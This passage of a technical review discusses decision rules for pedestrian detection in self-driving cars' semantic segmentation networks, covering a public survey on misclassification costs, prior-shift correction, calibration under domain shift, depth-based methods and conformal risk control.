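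Compared with the Bayes rule, passenger costs reduce the number of missed people by 28% within 46.5 metres but by only 14% within 20.6 metres, where the improvement is most urgent. They also raise the number of false human pixels for every 100 real ones from about 12 to 17. With the average costs of all respondents, mean IoU falls from 90.0% to 81.6%, probably in part because the survey left out the sky as harmless. The rule therefore never predicts sky and has to label those pixels as something else.

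The table of results contains an error that affects how large the problem looks. It lists 2,394 people within 46.5 metres and gives the 745 missed by the Bayes rule as 18.9% of them, but 745 is 31.1% of 2,394. All five percentages for this distance would fit a total of about 3,950. The preprint and the journal article both print the same figures. The percentages for the shorter distance fit their total of 817. The counts of missed people, and the differences between them, don't depend on which total is right.

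### Objections to the survey

The 412 respondents who rated the survey's difficulty gave it an average of 3.04 on a scale from 1 (very simple) to 5 (extremely complicated). Some struggled with the sliders or would have preferred school grades, and one wrote, "I struggled to empathize with an AI." Chan and colleagues deliberately showed people the actual costs, because hiding them would have repeated what they criticise in the Bayes rule. They concede that some respondents may have been too busy understanding the task to judge it well. They also showed both groups the same pictures, taken from the car, so only a line of text told the outside group where they were standing.

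The respondents were also self-selected. More than three quarters of those who gave their age were 24 or younger, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers came from one region and were probably more interested in the subject than most people. A larger and more representative sample could fix these problems, but not the reversal between the outside and passenger groups, which shows that people can't predict the effects of the numbers they choose. Chan and colleagues therefore propose showing respondents a bird's-eye view of who would be detected and who would be missed. That seems the better approach, since people could then choose between outcomes and leave the matrix to the engineers.

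Work on the ethics of self-driving cars often uses versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether a runaway trolley kills one person or five. Another objection from philosophers is that real cars will hardly ever face such a choice. Chan and colleagues answer that this doesn't apply to decision rules, because a segmentation system must apply one to every image. They take more seriously a related criticism that real decisions involve uncertain outcomes and people reason poorly about probabilities.

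Even a perfect survey would only establish what most people think, and a majority can be unfair to a minority. The German commission's rules set some limits. They require a car to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people, which supports unequal costs. They forbid offsetting victims against one another but allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Chan and colleagues conclude that a cost matrix is acceptable if it lowers the total number of injuries without reference to particular people. Their six groups are too coarse to give extra protection to, for example, wheelchair users. Chan and colleagues describe the choice of categories as a moral decision too.

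The practical objection is that a car that often brakes for no reason is useless, and if nobody buys it, it can't prevent accidents. Chan and colleagues agree, and treat usability as part of the moral calculation. They think the loss of about three percentage points in precision may be acceptable. But they measured precision in pixels and did not count false human segments, so their results don't show how often a car would brake unnecessarily. A few thousand false pixels in the middle of an empty road could cause a rear-end collision, but they would be harmless around the outline of a real pedestrian.

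### The industry's view

Two of the co-authors worked for Volkswagen and its software company Cariad, and the paper includes a section from the industry's point of view. According to that section, carmakers aim for a "positive risk balance", meaning less risk with the system than without it, and must also avoid "unreasonable" risk. The international standard for functional safety in road vehicles defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". A survey is one way to identify those concepts, and the section calls the approach a possible candidate for the design process.

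It adds three conditions. Carmakers have to judge safety for the whole vehicle, since other sensors or the path-planning software may correct a camera's mistake. Respondents need to understand the task. Researchers should compare the system with what human drivers see. The first condition weakens any conclusion from the braking-distance results, because overlooking a person in a camera image does not necessarily lead to an accident. The section also understates the increase in false positives, describing their rate as almost unchanged although false human pixels rose by about a third.

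None of the standards and guidelines that Chan and colleagues discuss sets confusion costs or a minimum recall for pedestrians. They report that no German, European or international ethics commission on automated driving mentions the problem of decision rules. Two relevant standards, one on AI in road vehicles and one on automated driving systems, were still in preparation in 2022, as was the EU's AI Act, which they describe as dealing with matters such as representative test data and human oversight. On their account, the developer could still choose the operating point.

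### Counting the misses that matter

A developer can make that choice easier by ignoring errors that don't matter. The survey's braking zones come from a tool that Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021) describe in *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*. The tool combines the labelled image with the distance to each pedestrian and reports misses separately for three nested zones, which end 12.5, 25 and 50 metres ahead. These distances correspond to emergency braking from 50 km/h, normal braking from that speed, and twice the normal braking distance.

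They tested it on 50 computer-generated images with 893 pedestrians. The network completely overlooked 244 of them, but only 15 of those were within 50 metres, the limit of the largest zone, and one was within 12.5 metres. It missed 5% of the pedestrians inside the largest zone and 39% of those beyond it. A count that treats all misses alike would therefore mostly measure how well the network detects people who are in no immediate danger.

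The result depends on what counts as detection and on where the zones end. If a pedestrian counts as detected only when the IoU is at least 50%, the misses within 50 metres rise from 15 to 125. Brüggemann and colleagues call their zones placeholders and ignore which way the car and the pedestrians are moving. They set the normal braking distance from 50 km/h at 25 metres, while the later survey paper used 46.5 metres for the same speed.

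Engineers from Opel's parent company Stellantis and the German Aerospace Center developed a similar idea for networks that draw boxes around pedestrians. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke et al., 2025) sorts missed pedestrians by whether they were in the foreground, in the background, or hidden by objects or a crowd. The foreground covers clearly visible people within about 22 metres, the distance a car needs for an emergency stop from 30 km/h. The paper appeared in November 2025 but has a 2022 copyright notice, so its networks are older than the publication date suggests.

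Feifel and colleagues also divide false positives into boxes that are the wrong size or slightly beside a real pedestrian, and "ghost detections", which have no pedestrian nearby. They consider ghosts the most disruptive for a car. This distinction addresses the weakness of the pixel counts in the survey paper, where a thicker outline and an imaginary pedestrian count the same.

They choose an operating point without a cost matrix. They lower the confidence threshold for boxes until the detector misses as few foreground pedestrians as possible, ideally none, and then count the ghosts. The detector with the fewest ghosts at that point produced 0.48 per image, which would be about five per second at ten images a second, before tracking or other sensors filter any out. A different type of network scored best on the usual benchmark. The number of ghosts also varied greatly between training runs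 of the same design, so a developer would have to reset the threshold for each trained network.

This method gives nearby pedestrians absolute priority and accepts however many ghosts result, which is a judgement about costs. It also can't guarantee that nobody is missed. Seven of the 44 detectors missed a foreground pedestrian even at the lowest threshold tested. The others found all 348 in the validation images, but that result is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 1%, even in similar scenes.

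## What the rules can and cannot do under domain shift

Chan, Gottschalk and their co-authors tested the rules on street scenes from the same datasets used to train the networks. A car on the road encounters other conditions, and any difference between the training data and the data encountered in use is a domain shift. In prior shift, only the class frequencies change. For example, a network trained on motorway scenes receives images with far more people in a city centre, but the people look much the same. Fog, darkness or another country also changes how people and roads look. The decision rules adjust for class frequencies, so their theory still applies under prior shift but not when appearance changes.

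### When only the class frequencies change

Write $p_{\text{old}}$ for probabilities in the training data and $p_{\text{new}}$ for those in use. Under prior shift the likelihood $p(x\mid k)$ is the same in both, and Bayes' theorem expresses it in two ways:

$$p(x\mid k)=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(k\mid x)\,p_{\text{old}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(k)}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(k\mid x)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(k)}$$

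Solving for the new posterior leaves a factor $p_{\text{old}}(x)/p_{\text{new}}(x)$, which is the same for every class. Nobody needs to know it, because the new posteriors must add up to one. The correction is therefore to multiply each posterior by the new prior over the old one and then renormalise:

$$p_{\text{new}}(k\mid x)=\frac{\dfrac{p_{\text{new}}(k)}{p_{\text{old}}(k)}\,p_{\text{old}}(k\mid x)}{\sum_j \dfrac{p_{\text{new}}(j)}{p_{\text{old}}(j)}\,p_{\text{old}}(j\mid x)}$$

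The usual reference for this is *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002). They already called the formula "well-known" and contributed a method for cases where the new frequencies are unknown.

If all classes are equally frequent in the new data, $p_{\text{new}}(k)$ cancels and only the posterior divided by the old prior remains. The maximum likelihood rule is thus the most accurate rule when all classes fill the same number of pixels, so that people take up as much of the image as road does. Real street scenes are not like this, so the rule almost always overcorrects for prior shift.

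Suppose that people become ten times as common relative to road, and that these are the only two plausible classes for a pixel. The correction multiplies the odds of person against road by ten. If $q$ is the network's original probability for person, the most accurate choice is person when $10q>1-q$, or when $q$ exceeds 1/11 (about 9%). On Volkswagen's data, the maximum likelihood rule multiplied the odds by 115, which lowered the threshold to 0.86%. The shift justifies a factor of ten. The remaining factor of 11.5 is justified if overlooking a person pixel is 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

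The correction can also raise the threshold. If people become a tenth as common, as they might when a network trained in towns is used on a motorway, the most accurate threshold rises to about 91%. A developer who cares about missed people would not want that threshold, but the example shows that domain shift alone is no reason to favour rare classes.

One strength of the maximum likelihood rule is that its recall for each class doesn't change when class frequencies change, as long as the likelihoods stay the same. It therefore still maximises recall averaged over classes. Its precision, however, depends on the class frequencies, which vary with where the car is. Suppose a rule finds 90% of person pixels and mislabels 1% of road pixels as person. Its precision is 78% when there are 25 road pixels for each person pixel, but falls to 44% when there are 115.

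### A controlled case with small photographs

The nearest the group came to a controlled test of prior shift was the trial of MetaFusion on CIFAR-10, whose 60,000 photographs fall into ten equally large classes. Chan and colleagues trained ten networks, each with 90% of the images of one class removed at random. They then tested all ten on 10,000 images in which every class was equally common. Random removal changes how often the network sees a cat but not what cats look like, and equal frequencies in the test are what the maximum likelihood rule assumes. The averages over the ten networks were:

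| Rule | Missed images of the rare class (of 1,000) | False positives | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 611 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Maximum likelihood | 271 | 432 | 76.6% |
| MetaFusion | 415 | 143 | 76.7% |

Compared with the Bayes rule, the maximum likelihood rule recovered 340 images and added 393 false positives, yet it labeled about 111 more of the 10,000 images correctly overall. This is possible because a false positive adds an error only if the Bayes rule had labeled the image correctly. Given the net gain, that can have been true of only about 229 of the 393. The other 164 or so changed from one wrong label to another.

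The same rule lowered mean IoU on Cityscapes. The training and validation images come from similar streets, so road is far more common than people in both, and the rule discards this information although it is still correct. Mean IoU also penalises false positives heavily for rare classes. The rule added slightly more than one false positive for each recovered image on CIFAR-10, but 11 for each recovered segment on Cityscapes with the weaker network.

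The test is good evidence that the correction works when its assumptions hold. It is weaker evidence for MetaFusion, because the filter was trained by cross-validation on labelled images from the balanced test set. In a real shift, a developer would have to collect and label such images first. The filter also reversed more than half of the maximum likelihood rule's improvement on cats, the hardest class. The Bayes rule missed 915 of 1,000 cats, the maximum likelihood rule 452 and MetaFusion 691.

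### People in unusual places

A change in where people appear is a local form of prior shift. One example is a cropped image from Chan and colleagues, in which using global priors mislabelled a person as an information sign, while using position-specific priors recovered the person. They say it shows a benefit "for images outside of the network's learned experience".

The global priors were 0.22% for persons and 0.67% for information signs. Between these two classes, those priors set the threshold for choosing "person" at about 25%, so the network must have given "person" a lower probability than that. The position-specific priors lowered the threshold enough to change the label. Both are forms of the maximum likelihood rule, so the image doesn't show how that rule compares with the Bayes rule. A proper test would need many people in unusual places and a count of how often the same low priors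 produce false "person" labels there.

### Estimating the new frequencies

The frequency of people on the next road is not known in advance. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. Starting from the training priors, the algorithm corrects all posteriors using the current estimate of the new priors, then averages the corrected posteriors to get the next estimate. It repeats these two steps until the estimate stops changing.

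One test of the method used artificial data with two classes and a network trained on equal numbers of each. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the method estimated its share at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. With the true frequencies, accuracy would have been 94.0%.

The method needs good probabilities from the network. If there has been no shift, it should return the original class frequencies. According to *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), it does so only if the "old priors" are the network's average predicted probabilities. If they are class counts from the labels instead, and the network's probabilities are biased, the correction could do harm. The Wuppertal group uses such class counts as its priors, so a similar mismatch could make the maximum likelihood rule correct too much or too little.

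Newer methods relax some of these demands. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) first counts the classes among the network's confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining images from most to least certain, corrects each prediction with the current count and adds the resulting label to that count. This needs less exact calibration than EM and gave better estimates on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) updates its estimate as data arrive, which would suit a car driving from a motorway into a town.

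All these methods assume that the likelihoods haven't changed. If they have, the estimate can make the results worse. Suppose a network assigns people lower probabilities at night because they are hard to see. EM would then lower the prior for people, as if they had become rarer, and even more of them would be overlooked.

### When appearance changes

In fog or at night, $p(x\mid k)$ itself changes, so the derivation fails at its first step. Dividing the posterior by the prior still gives the likelihood under training conditions, but those conditions no longer hold. If the training images were taken by day, the rule assigns a night-time image to the class under which that image would have been most likely in daylight. If dark, blurred patches in the training images were mostly shaded road, the rule may label a pedestrian in a dark coat as road, and adjusting for class frequency will not correct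 that error.

The second weakness is calibration. The maximum likelihood rule's decisions depend on whether a probability is, say, 0.5% or 1%, so small errors matter. Zhang and colleagues note that deep networks are often overconfident. Suppose that under unfamiliar conditions a network squares the true odds, so that a pedestrian with true odds of 1 to 10 gets odds of 1 to 100. The rule's threshold of 0.86% then corresponds to a true probability of about 8.5%, and the rule misses pedestrians whose true probability lies between those values. The Bayes rule's threshold stays at 50%, because even odds remain even when squared. A network can also become less certain, for example in fog. If it then gives "person" a probability of 1% across the whole carriageway, the maximum likelihood rule labels the carriageway as person. The maximum likelihood rule finds more people than the Bayes rule in good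 conditions, but it is more fragile when calibration fails.

Williams, De Martini and colleagues call accurate uncertainty estimation on shifted data "a significant challenge" in *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024). Anyone using the maximum likelihood rule in new conditions should first check the network's small probabilities there, which requires labelled images.

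Some losses cannot be prevented by any decision rule. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that no prior correction can recover a label that a classifier has given zero probability. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but a very small probability has the same effect. If a pedestrian gets a probability of 0.001%, multiplying the odds by 115 raises it to only about 0.1%.

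A decision rule also can't identify an object if the network has no class for it. Williams and colleagues show a road scene with a horse, an animal their network was never trained to recognise. Any label the network gives the horse is wrong, but labelling it as something static is especially dangerous because the car may drive on. They let the network label a pixel as uncertain when its features aren't close enough to those of any known class, which it learns to do from unlabelled images of the new surroundings. On the hardest of their three test areas, this method beat other ways of detecting errors by up to 10.7% on a measure like MetaSeg's AUROC. It can flag an object the network doesn't recognise, but it doesn't find more pedestrians.

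### Adding depth

Using other evidence is a better way to find people whom the network rates as improbable. Maag and Rottmann (2022) did this, without Gottschalk, in *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation*. One network estimates a depth map, which gives the distance to each point in the scene, from a single camera image. A second network uses only this map to mark each pixel as foreground (road users) or background. If it marks a pixel as foreground but the ordinary segmentation network chose a background class, the pixel gets the most probable foreground class instead. A MetaSeg-type filter then removes doubtful segments. Maag and Rottmann hope that a pedestrian's shape in depth changes less between places than their colour and texture do.

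The segmentation networks and the filter were trained on Cityscapes and tested on three other datasets. A2D2 adds motorways and country roads, LostAndFound contains small obstacles on the road, and India Driving shows Indian traffic with animals and auto rickshaws. At equal precision, recall for foreground segments rose by up to 13.24 percentage points on these datasets, compared with at most 2.71 points on Cityscapes. As in the MetaFusion tests, any overlap counted as a detection.

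The 13.24 points are the best case, and they somewhat overstate the benefit of the depth information, because the comparison was with a segmentation network that had no filter. When both sides of the comparison used a filter, the stronger of two segmentation networks still improved on all three datasets. On A2D2, for example, the area under its precision-recall curve rose from 68.7% to 80.2%. But the weaker network got worse on A2D2, where its recall at 80% precision fell from 58.7% to 26.9% with one depth estimator and to 19.3% with the other.

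The results for people are more modest. With the stronger network, the area for persons was 83.1% on Cityscapes, but only 40.7% on A2D2 and 39.7% on India Driving. The better depth estimator raised both of the lower figures to about 49%, recovering roughly a fifth of the drop under domain shift.

The experiment is also relevant to MetaFusion, which uses the same kind of filter. Without its filter, the depth method did worse than the original network on every dataset. Retraining the weaker network's filter with about 100 labelled images from A2D2 raised the area from 42.2% to 82.6%. A filter trained in one place can evidently fail in another, and a small amount of local data may fix it. Maag and Rottmann cite MetaFusion but compare their method only with the usual rule, so their results don't show how the maximum likelihood rule would perform on the same images.

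### Training networks for unseen conditions

Most research on domain shift in segmentation tries to improve the network itself. Domain generalisation means training a network to work in places from which it has seen no images. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) review more than 40 such methods in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, concentrating on networks trained on computer-generated scenes and tested on real ones.

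The survey describes a move to foundation models, large networks pre-trained on huge collections of web images. Developers adapt these to segmentation while trying to preserve what the networks learned in pre-training. When networks were trained on scenes from Grand Theft Auto V and tested on three real datasets, the best average mean IoU was 48.0% with an older type of network and 68.3% with a foundation model. Results with the older type had improved by only 0.9 points since early 2023.

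Schwonberg and Gottschalk object that some of the older methods use real photographs during training, which avoids the problem they are supposed to solve. The same doubt applies to foundation models, whose web-scale training data probably include many street photographs. This matters for a scientific comparison, but much less to a carmaker.

Training on real street images gives higher scores. *Rein++* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapted a foundation model using only labelled images from Cityscapes. The model averaged 71.7% on three other real datasets, one of which contains only images taken in fog, rain, snow or at night.

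Night scenes remain hard, at least for small networks. In *LASA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on Grand Theft Auto V. It scored 51.3% in fog and 50.3% in snow but only 23.7% at night, which was still 8.6 points better than the best earlier method in their comparison.

These gains are far larger than anything a decision rule has achieved for mean IoU, but neither the survey nor these two studies count overlooked people. A network that generalises well still needs a decision rule. Such a network may leave less for the maximum likelihood rule to recover, as the stronger network did on Cityscapes, but its probabilities may also be more reliable in new conditions, and both effects would need testing.

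### Setting the threshold from observed misses

Conformal risk control does not need well-calibrated probabilities. It chooses the threshold by counting misses on labelled images and guarantees an average miss rate for future images. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) describes the method for medical scans, but the same approach would work for pedestrians.

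A developer first sets the acceptable share $\alpha$ of missed person pixels. For each possible threshold $t$, the developer then measures the average share missed, $\hat R_n(t)$, on $n$ labelled images that the network hasn't seen in training. The method picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n\,\hat R_n(t)+1}{n+1}\leq\alpha$$

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the network misses every person pixel in the next image. With 500 images and a target of 5%, the measured share can be at most 4.8%. A target of 1% requires at least 99 images, even if the network misses nothing.

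The guarantee is an average over images and pixels, so a network can meet it while always missing small, distant pedestrians, who take up few pixels. The guarantee also sets no limit on false positives. If the network can't tell people from road, the method may have to label almost everything as person.

Most importantly for domain shift, the guarantee requires the labelled images and the images in use to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A threshold set on daytime images therefore has no guarantee at night. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) suggests either using new labelled data or giving more weight to the labelled images that most resemble the new ones.

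Reweighting works if image content that looks the same is equally likely to belong to a given class in both domains, an assumption known as covariate shift. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) warns that this may not hold between hospitals, in which case correcting for differences in appearance may not be enough. On the road, a grey smudge might usually be a mark on the lens in clear weather but a pedestrian in fog, and reweighting clear-weather images would not reveal that change.

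Two refinements address the other weaknesses. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (2026) divides the data into groups, for example by object size, and controls the miss rate averaged over the groups, so that a rare group counts as much as a common one. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) makes choosing the threshold part of training the network. On images of gut polyps, this cut the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the permitted miss rate.
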